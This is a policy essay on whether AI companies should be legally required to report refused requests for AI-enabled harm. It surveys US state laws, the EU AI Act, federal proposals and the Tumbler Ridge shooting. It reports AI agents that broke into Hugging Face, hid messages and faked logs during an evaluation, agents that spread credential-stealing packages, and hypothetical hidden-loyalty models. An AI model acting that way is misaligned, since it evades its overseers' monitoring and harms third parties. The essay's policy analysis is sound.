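# Legal duties to report approaches seeking AI-enabled harm: design and precedents

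## What an approach is, and what AI companies must report today

A duty to report is a legal obligation to tell somebody, usually a public authority, about something one has learned. Banks in most countries must report suspicious payments, and doctors and teachers in many places must report suspected child abuse. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now passed laws that impose reporting duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Broadly, those companies must report only after a model has injured people or escaped its developer's control, or after an intruder has gained access to it and someone has been hurt as a result. If a company refuses a request to help cause harm, none of the four laws requires it to report the request.

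The gap matters because a refusal seldom stops the person who asked. A spy turned away by one engineer can try her colleague, and a customer refused by one chatbot can open an account with a competitor. Some people who want to close the gap favour a mandatory report to the government. Others would leave the decision to each company, under rules that it publishes in advance. A third group wants reports to go to somebody else as well as the government, because a government may be the one asking.

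### Approaches, incidents and ordinary misuse

An *approach* is a contact in which someone asks, offers or pressures a person or company to help cause serious harm with AI, whether or not they accept. The *requester* is the individual, group or state that makes the approach. An approach is complete as soon as the message arrives, so offering an engineer a bribe for such help over dinner counts even if the engineer leaves without answering.

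An *incident* is an event in which an AI system has already caused harm, escaped a safeguard or been stolen. An approach that somebody accepts may lead to an incident months later. An incident usually leaves logs, victims or a missing file, but a refused approach may leave only one person's memory of a conversation, which makes it harder to prove and much easier to keep quiet about.

Most misuse of chatbots is not serious enough to count as an approach. Users ask every day for phishing messages, forged references and answers to exam questions, and companies respond by refusing or closing accounts. A request made to a chatbot rather than a person can still be an approach, because a customer who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon is asking the company's service to contribute to mass harm. How serious the harm must be is open to argument. The American state laws use a threshold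 of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. This threshold is hard to apply to requests, because few requesters say how many people they intend to hurt.

A lawful request is not an approach in the sense used here, even if it appals half of a company's staff, as a defence ministry's open attempt to buy a model for military planning might. But the legality of a request may be disputed, especially when the requester holds public office and has lawyers willing to approve it. Secrecy can help identify unlawful requests, though it is an imperfect guide because much legitimate defence work is classified. But a request to hide a model's real purpose from the company's own board or from the courts has far fewer innocent explanations.

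Four invented cases cover most of the ground:

- Case 1: a foreign intelligence officer offers an engineer at an AI company money to alter a model secretly.
- Case 2: an anonymous customer asks a chatbot for help with a dangerous pathogen, and the chatbot refuses.
- Case 3: a senior official of the company's own government asks the chief executive for a model with a *hidden loyalty*, meaning a concealed disposition, trained into the model, to serve one person or group.
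- Case 4: the chief executive asks an employee for the same thing.

Suppose the answer is no every time. In case 1 the engineer may be the only witness outside the foreign service, and she may be frightened. In case 2 the company's servers hold a full written record but no name. In case 3 the obvious *recipient* of a report (the person or body to whom it must go) is the government that employs the requester. In case 4 an employee who follows the usual advice to tell the company may end up telling the requester.

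### The American state laws

California legislated first. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), generally known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. It binds "frontier developers", a category that takes in anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. That term is the law's *trigger*, the fact that brings the duty into force, and it has four categories:

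1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their modification or removal, where death or bodily injury results;
2. harm from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk";
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

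"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's storage, use or deployment, will contribute materially to harming more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

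SB 53 also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it learns that a critical safety incident has put anyone in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. This shorter deadline does not widen the range of things a developer must report, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

New York and Illinois adopted these four categories almost word for word. New York's governor signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and the attorney general announced an enforcement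 unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Illinois act's reporting duty also starts on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for published safety frameworks and outside audits do not start until 2028. As of early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in force.

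The later New York and Illinois laws allow 72 hours for a report, where California allows 15 days, and both keep the 24-hour rule. The deadline can also start when the developer is less certain that an incident has occurred. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the codified reporting clause, the 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. It requires reports to go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, while New York's go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services.

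Penalties are modest by industry standards. California can recover up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can recover up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. All three states require frontier developers of any size to report, but they can penalize only "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to do so.

None of the four cases triggers any of these laws. In case 1, the officer's offer does not affect the model's weights. Even if the engineer had taken the money and altered the model, the company would owe the state a report under the first category only after a death or an injury. In case 2, the chatbot refused and so contributed to no harm. If it had helped, the second category would still not apply until harm followed.

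Cases 3 and 4 fit the statutes even less well. The listed routes to catastrophe concern weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, and a model that secretly favours one politician need not involve any of them. If somebody built such a model, the fourth category would come closest to covering it, since a model with a hidden loyalty might well deceive the people who monitor it. But the deception has to be "against the frontier developer". If the developer's chief executive ordered the loyalty, a court would have to decide whether the model was deceiving the developer or obeying it.

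Another obstacle in Case 3 is that the California Legislature excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois copied the exclusion. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A demand for a secret loyalty is hard to describe as lawful activity, but the company would have to decide by itself that the demand was unlawful and say so in writing to a state agency, which may then forward the report to the federal government.

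Even in setting out what a report must contain, the states assume that something has gone wrong with a model. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model, but it need not identify who wanted the harm done.

One provision would let a company bring approaches within the law voluntarily. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". None of the three acts requires a developer to promise in its framework to report every attempt to recruit its engineers, but a developer that made this promise could be fined for breaking it.

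### What an employee may say

The state laws do more to help employees who want to report dangers than to ensure that authorities learn of them. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A disclosure that accuses an officer or director is withheld from that person. This exception is valuable in case 4 because it keeps the report from the chief executive.

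The protection is limited at the stage of an approach. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out the engineer best placed to install a hidden loyalty. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. A request that went nowhere is weak evidence of either. Other staff can fall back on California's general whistleblower statute, which Kodama and Chen (2026) quote for laboratory employees in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. It protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of state or federal law. It is doubtful whether asking for a hidden loyalty violates any law before anyone has built one or lied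 about it. An employee who reports case 4 may find that nobody was obliged to consider her report and that the statute did not clearly protect her.

### How much turns on a definition

An incident in July 2026 showed that even a serious attack, let alone an approach, can fall outside these categories. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the intruders were agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, that had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the episode to argue for better information-sharing rules.

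California's duty had been in force for more than six months. But the breach did not trigger it, and OpenAI came forward voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The duty's categories explain why. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the harm has to reach the threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars, and no public account puts it near that.

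Whether the breach falls under the fourth category is less clear, because that category doesn't require a casualty. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring. OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but the exemption covers only evaluations *designed to elicit* such behaviour, and a test of hacking ability is not obviously a test of deceit. A regulator could argue either way. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and broader bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the breach.

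California eventually acted by another route, suing OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A lawsuit of that kind depends on an event becoming public, and in this case the victim was the first to disclose it. A refused approach has no victim to disclose it, and the statute cannot cover one if even a swarm of agents inside another company's servers could fall outside it.

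### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies more widely than the state laws, but its reporting duty is also triggered by harm. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which generally include models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

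Article 3 of the Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following: a person's death or serious harm to a person's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas the American definition of catastrophic risk sets its threshold for deaths at more than fifty. The state laws have no counterpart to the fundamental-rights provision, which could cover a model with a hidden loyalty once someone had used it to, for example, discriminate unlawfully against an official's opponents.

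The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter; Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way. METR's comparison of the four laws, updated on 28 July 2026, lists the Code's reporting windows: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Until the incident is resolved, the company must report again at least every four weeks. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office's power to enforce them dates from 2 August 2026.

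The EU has a separate reporting window for cybersecurity breaches, so the Hugging Face attack is more likely to count there than in California. That window could also cover case 1 if the engineer had agreed and tampered with the weights. It does not cover an offer she refused, because the offer is neither an incident nor a malfunction of an AI system, and it led to nothing. The other three cases are not reportable for the same reason. Case 3 may also fall outside the Act because the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an official might well describe the request in those terms.

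### Federal law and what users type

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US federal requirement that AI developers disclose dangerous model behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. The rules that apply to them are general. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product. A refused request involves no breach and ordinarily no loss to investors or consumers, so these rules usually don't require a company to report it. General criminal law also seldom punishes silence alone.

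Case 2 raises an extra problem because the evidence consists of a customer's own words. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute of 1986, generally bars companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of their users' communications. One exception, in section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, allows a provider to disclose contents to a governmental body if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of being killed or seriously hurt, and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. A parallel exception covers account records, which might help to identify an anonymous customer.

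The exception allows a company that believes an attack is imminent to call the police, but the statute does not require it to. A separate federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Companies decide for themselves whether to report anything else, an arrangement that drew criticism after the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

The permission applies only if the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency and that it cannot wait. One alarming question about a pathogen will often fall short of that if the person logs off after being refused, since they may be a terrorist, a novelist or a bored student. It is also unsettled how far the Act, which was written for email and rented computer time, applies to conversations with a chatbot, and a cautious lawyer will advise as though it does. A law that made companies report case 2 would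 therefore have to create its own exception to the Act as well as a duty to report.

The other three cases involve no customer's messages, so the Act does not bar disclosure. It leaves the engineer in case 1 and the chief executive in case 3 free to tell anyone what they heard. The table shows how the laws as they stand in December 2026 apply to the four cases, each of which ends in a refusal. New York's and Illinois's laws are due to start on 1 January 2027.

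| Refused approach | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: foreign officer and engineer | No report. Secret changes to the weights would normally count only after a death or injury | No report. Actual tampering might count as a serious cybersecurity breach | Not relevant |
| Case 2: anonymous customer and pathogen | No report. Harm on a catastrophic scale would count | No report. A single resulting death would count | Disclosure to government allowed in an emergency, never required |
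| Case 3: official and chief executive | No report. Lawful federal activity lies outside "catastrophic risk" | No report. Later harm might count, subject to the national security exclusion | Not relevant |
| Case 4: chief executive and employee | No report. Some staff have protection if they choose to speak | No report. Later harm, including to fundamental rights, might count | Not relevant |

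## The case for a mandatory report to government

The law could require AI companies to report serious approaches to a public authority, even when the companies refuse to help. Most published arguments for reporting duties in AI concern incidents. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers that "adverse event reporting" helps authorities see what models do after release and where existing law has gaps. The same reasoning applies to approaches, and reporting them has the further advantage that the report can arrive before anyone gets hurt.

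### Warning the next company

A company that refuses a requester protects only its own model. The requester still has his money and his plan, and he may have learned from the refusal which words to avoid. The next company will judge his request without knowing that another company refused it. He needs to find only one company with weak safeguards, or one employee whose debts make him willing to take a bribe.

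Under a reporting duty, each refusal would add to the government's record of the person who asked. Suppose five companies refuse the same man, and each has a one-in-five chance of reporting him. The chance that the government receives no report is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. If a legal duty raised each company's chance of reporting to nine in ten, that would fall to one in 100,000. These figures are invented, and treating the companies' decisions as independent overstates the duty's benefit, since all five may overlook the same well-disguised request. But even a much smaller improvement would make it risky for him to keep asking.

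The authority also has to pass the warning on to other companies, or those approached later will be no better prepared than those approached earlier. A statute has to provide for this separately, because the confidentiality rules that protect a report also limit who may see it.

### Joining fragments

Some approaches look harmless until somebody puts them side by side. Imagine that four companies have these experiences in the same month:

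- A chatbot refuses to tell a self-described vaccine researcher how to make a virus spread more easily.
- A cloud provider turns away a new customer who wants to train a biology model further and asks to pay without proving his identity.
- A start-up that sells protein-design software declines to supply a version without the filter that blocks toxins.
- A recruiter offers an engineer at an AI company a generous fee to explain how her employer's biological safeguards decide what to block, and she says no.

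Each of the four approaches has an innocent explanation. Biologists complain about filters that block legitimate work, and consultants often pay for industry knowledge. If the same payment card or email address turns up in all four, those explanations become harder to believe.

Another invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the odds are 100,000 to 1 against any such requester planning an attack, and that an attacker is ten times as likely as an innocent person to make each of these approaches. By Bayes' rule, each approach shortens the odds by a factor of ten, provided the approaches are independent evidence. A company that sees only one could reasonably do nothing, because the odds are still 10,000 to 1 against. For an authority that sees all four, the odds are 10 to 1 against, or a 9% chance that the requester is planning an attack, which most police forces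 would think worth a visit.

The calculation overstates the case if the four approaches are not independent, and a real vaccine researcher who keeps running into filters might well make three of them. The authority also needs names, card numbers or addresses to connect the reports, and existing state laws do not require them.

The 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, is a real case of scattered information, although it involved violent conversations with a chatbot and no known request for help with an attack. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the suspect's descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and the company closed the account without telling the police because it saw no credible, imminent threat, as Van Dort recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. The police, meanwhile, knew about the shooter's mental-health crises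 and about firearms in the home, according to an essay from a Canadian think tank, CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*

The essay treats this as a reason for caution because AI companies see fragments of language without the context needed to interpret them, and a legal duty would push them to send the police large numbers of ambiguous referrals. A supporter of the duty can point out that OpenAI could not get the police's information but could easily have given the police its own. The disagreement is over whether an overstretched police force would have picked out OpenAI's referral from the rest.

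That problem is hard to avoid by raising the reporting threshold. None of the four hypothetical approaches is plainly criminal, so a duty to report only plainly criminal requests would cover none of them. An authority can connect fragments of information only if companies send it many reports that turn out to be insignificant.

### A reason to refuse

A duty may also help the person who receives the approach. In case 1, a foreign officer offers an engineer money to secretly alter a model. He can ask her to think it over and keep the conversation between them. A duty to report would make even keeping quiet an offence, so she could end the discussion by saying that she must report it. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that, in general, a negotiator can gain strength by visibly giving up the power to concede.

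The chief executive in case 3 could use the same defence against a senior official. Reporting a powerful official by choice looks like an accusation, and he may take revenge. If the law requires the report, the chief executive can say that it left no choice. Van Dort makes a milder version of this argument about chatbot companies. She thinks a duty to report would relieve them of the stress and potential liability of deciding for themselves when to call the police.

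The defence works only if the requester knows about the duty and believes that the other person will obey it. A fine for silence will not outweigh a threat to someone's family. The duty would also have to bind individuals, whereas existing state laws require only developers to report. A requester who expects a report may ask more carefully, through an intermediary or in hypothetical terms, so that nobody can say exactly what he wanted. That would make approaches less effective but harder to recognise.

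### One rule for every company

A company that decides alone to report its customers' requests takes a commercial risk. Customers with confidential work may prefer a competitor that promises not to report them, and some will leave even if they have nothing to hide. A legal duty to report removes this disadvantage among the companies it covers, but it cannot stop a requester from turning to a foreign company or to a model that anyone can download.

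In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules that would include incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is weak support for a duty to report approaches, because the request concerned incidents and a large company may welcome paperwork that its smaller rivals can less easily afford.

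OpenAI's record illustrates what can happen when companies choose what to report. It told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but not about an episode in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's duty may partly explain the omission. It also warns that competitive considerations could make a company change its mind about how open to be. A common rule would therefore have to be clear as well as compulsory, though a refused request is harder to define than a cyberattack.

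### Proposals that need a transaction or a failure

No bill introduced in 2026 appears to expressly require a company to report an approach it has refused. Several proposals come close, and they differ mainly in what triggers their requirements.

The US Department of Commerce made the earliest proposal in January 2024. American cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have had to report certain foreign customers to the department within 15 days. The duty would have applied when a provider knew of a transaction that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The provider would have had to judge who the customer was and what the model might be able to do, but not what the customer intended. The proposal would not have covered customers the provider turned away, because there would have been no transaction to report.

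The department was carrying out an instruction in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule, and none appears to have followed.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a broader bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models that the Department of Commerce designates as potentially dangerous. They would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" had occurred. The department would have to require faster reports where there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and pass those on to ten members of Congress within 48 hours. The ten include the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the minority leaders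 of both chambers, so some recipients would always be from outside the president's party. Developers would also have to file supplemental reports as they learned more, and the department would have 30 days to tell the same members about those.

Reportable activity includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight, the theft of its weights, and capabilities that could materially help people build weapons or attack important software. It also includes near misses, but only those in which something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. One example in the bill is a user's lack of capability or intent. In case 2, an anonymous customer asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen and the chatbot refuses. The near-miss provision does not apply because the safeguard worked. If the chatbot had given dangerous help that the customer was too incompetent to use, the developer might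 have had to report it.

The bill comes closer to covering case 1. It covers attempted theft of weights if the developer thinks the attempt had a credible prospect of success. An officer's offer to buy a copy from an engineer with access might qualify, although a lawyer could argue that an offer is not yet an attempt. The officer in case 1 wants a secret alteration instead, so the company would have to rely on the near-miss provision. It could argue that the engineer's honesty was luck and not a company safeguard. But the harm must also have been "reasonably likely to occur", which is hard to argue when she refused the offer at once. The bill does not cover cases 3 and 4, which involve models that nobody has built.

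PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) quotes Moran as saying that the bill's purpose is to inform the government "when something goes wrong with a high-capability AI system". A refused approach does not fit that description, because refusal is the right outcome. But the bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to add other "circumstances" relating to serious harm by regulation. If the bill passed, the department might be able to extend the duty to approaches without another act of Congress.

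Two other provisions would suit a duty to report approaches. A report would have to include any known or suspected "threat actor", which would help an authority connect several requests to one person. Governments could not use a report to regulate or punish the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty, though they could use evidence they obtained independently. The Moran bill offers no comparable protection to an employee who reports against her employer's wishes. Failure to report could cost up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence.

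### Proposals that could cover a refusal

California may widen its own law, SB 53. Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments, including a new definition of "critical safety incident" that covers loss of control like the Hugging Face breach. The order does not itself require companies to report anything. The Institute for Law & AI has responded by proposing changes under which reports would still go to the Office of Emergency Services. It proposes no new deadline for incident reports, so the current limits of 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life, would presumably remain.

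Most of its new triggers are events that an outsider could verify, such as unauthorised access to unreleased weights or an autonomous cyberattack, and they would count whether or not harm followed. It also adds a much broader category, which covers near misses, and any other incident that the developer believes "bears materially on public safety, public health, or national security". A foreign intelligence service's attempt to recruit an engineer seems to fit this category, if an attempt counts as an incident. This is the only one of the American legislative proposals that could plausibly cover case 1 without amendment.

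The institute ties this category to the developer's own opinion so that companies will know when the duty applies. But this also lets a company that does not want to report avoid the duty by concluding that the approach was immaterial, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the company believed otherwise. In case 4, the chief executive makes the request and may also decide what counts as the developer's opinion.

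California's officials can already pass an incident report to other parts of government, including federal agencies, but not to rival developers whose models have the same weakness. Another of the institute's proposed amendments would let the state send those developers confidential alerts.

Van Dort, writing in a Minnesota law journal in March 2026, proposes a rule that would require providers to send a tipline any content their algorithms flagged as a serious threat of harm, whether or not the company had helped. The tipline would consult a body of experts, who would decide whether to tell the police. She models the scheme on the federal child-abuse tipline, which requires reports as soon as reasonably possible, but she sets no deadline herself. She also points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires online platforms to report some threats to life.

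Van Dort's scheme would cover case 2 if the company's software flagged the question about the pathogen. But she aims at credible threats of serious and imminent harm, and if "threat" meant a stated plan to hurt someone, the scheme might not cover the case, because the customer may have asked only a technical question. The scheme does not apply to an offer over dinner or a conversation between a chief executive and an official. Van Dort concedes that a duty to report may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was unclear, but she would rather have experts than companies make the difficult decisions.

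Other 2026 bills are further from requiring companies to report such requests. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a version of California's four categories but counts tampering with weights and loss of control even when nobody is injured. A refused request involves neither tampering nor loss of control. House Science Committee Republicans' summary of *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI. In Canada, Bill C-34 would cover major chatbots as well as social media. A parliamentary committee is expected to start amending it in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Operators would still decide whether to call the police, but according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, they would have to describe any protocol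 they have for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they use it.

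## The case for company discretion with published rules

Opponents of mandatory reporting would let each company decide when to tell the authorities about an approach, provided it published its criteria in advance and later disclosed how often it had used them. Much of the debate over this arrangement has taken place in Canada, because OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people. Her case began with violent chats rather than a refused request for help, so it bears most directly on case 2, in which an anonymous customer asks a chatbot about a pathogen.

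### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot dead her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts eight people killed and 27 wounded; some news reports give nine deaths because they include the shooter. Six of the dead were children (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

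OpenAI had reviewed her account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They concluded that she had broken the company's rules, and OpenAI banned the account. But they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required before reporting a user to the police. Staff had discussed alerting the Canadian authorities but decided against it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

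The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

Later reporting suggests the chats went beyond violent fantasy. Joveski summarises a *Mother Jones* investigation, which alleged in November 2026 that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If that is right, she sought and received practical help, which makes the case closer to an approach than it first seemed. It is unclear how much of this the reviewers could have seen in June 2025.

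### How OpenAI's rule changed

The public learned of the ban from the *Wall Street Journal* ten days after the shooting. Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister threatened to legislate if the company did not change its policy quickly. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting.

She wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers could now refer a user if they saw a potential risk of imminent violence, even if the user had not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria "if it were discovered today". She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

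Outsiders cannot easily check that claim. OpenAI had not published the chats, and it applied the new criteria to them knowing what the user had gone on to do. It had also not answered repeated questions about when it changed the criteria, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If "several months ago" is accurate, OpenAI would have had criteria that caught this account before the shooting, while there was still time to call the police, but it apparently did not apply them to people it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon asked for such a review in March, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year.

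OpenAI described its policy publicly in April. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* keeps the test of "imminent and credible risk" but repeats that a user need not spell out the target, means and timing. Anyone can now read the rule and argue that it is too strict or too loose, which was much harder in June 2025.

OpenAI's figures are less informative. On 30 October 2026 the company disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without such details, readers cannot tell whether 200 is far too many or far too few. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing referrals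 by country.

A case that OpenAI cites as a success also shows how much depends on what a company sends to the authorities. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer's conversations with ChatGPT, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. Brazilian police arrested the man, accusing him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his young son and attacking the police. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI made the referral voluntarily, and no public rule required it to send the whole conversation.

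### Privacy, missing context and state access

Soon after the shooting, Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, argued against requiring companies to report threats. His *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot tells people and requiring its owner to monitor what people tell the chatbot. A company can report threats only if it looks for them, so a duty to report encourages it to read more of its users' conversations. Geist also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, since almost everything people write now passes through some technology company. He told BetaKit that Canadians would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot.

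Supporters of a mandate can reply that OpenAI was already scanning conversations without being legally required to. A duty could cover only what a company has already noticed. This would avoid forcing companies to search, but it would also reward them for noticing less, since a company that switched off its detection system would have nothing it was required to report.

Geist would legally require companies to disclose their safety policies in full, including the standard for doing more than banning a user, and to publish yearly totals of what they hand over to governments and the police. The public could then judge a company by whether it followed a sensible process, even when the outcome was terrible. If the published standards proved too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones. He mainly objects to low reporting thresholds, so a narrow duty introduced after some years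 of published figures might be close to his position.

Robert Diab, the law professor who wrote the CIGI essay on compelled reporting, doubts that AI companies can do what a mandate would require. Canadian law already requires reports from doctors who suspect child abuse, banks that see suspicious payments and internet providers that find child sexual abuse material. In Diab's view, these groups detect a possible crime, whereas an AI company has to interpret someone's language and predict what that person will do. Even health professionals find this hard, even though they may know a patient's psychiatric history and whether there is a gun in the house.

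The Tumbler Ridge police had much of that information. Officers had visited the shooter's home several times over her mental health, and she had been hospitalized against her will more than once. They had also seized guns from the household, and the guns' lawful owner petitioned to get them back. The chats might therefore have meant more to the police than they did to OpenAI, though nobody can know whether a referral would have changed the police response.

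Some people have proposed sending reports to a body of trained threat assessors instead of directly to the police, much as Canadian banks report to a financial intelligence agency. Diab accepts that this could reduce unnecessary reports to the police, but the assessors would still depend on automated analysis of millions of private conversations. He expects people to stop confiding in chatbots if they think anything they say may reach the police. The experience of banks and online platforms can help settle whether false alarms would overwhelm the police. Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each large provider, with advice from police and mental-health experts. That could produce better criteria than a hurried statute. But a provider can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and governments cannot negotiate one with an anonymous developer who releases a model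 for anyone to download.

In a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, Hannaford (2026) argues that compulsory reporting would make it normal for the state to obtain private conversations without a judge's approval. He links this to Bill C-22, a separate proposal that would let police obtain subscriber information on "reasonable grounds to suspect" instead of the stricter "reasonable grounds to believe". He also argues that people will ask fewer questions if they expect the state to read them. He would keep strong warrant requirements and limit state access to cases involving serious, imminent and credible threats.

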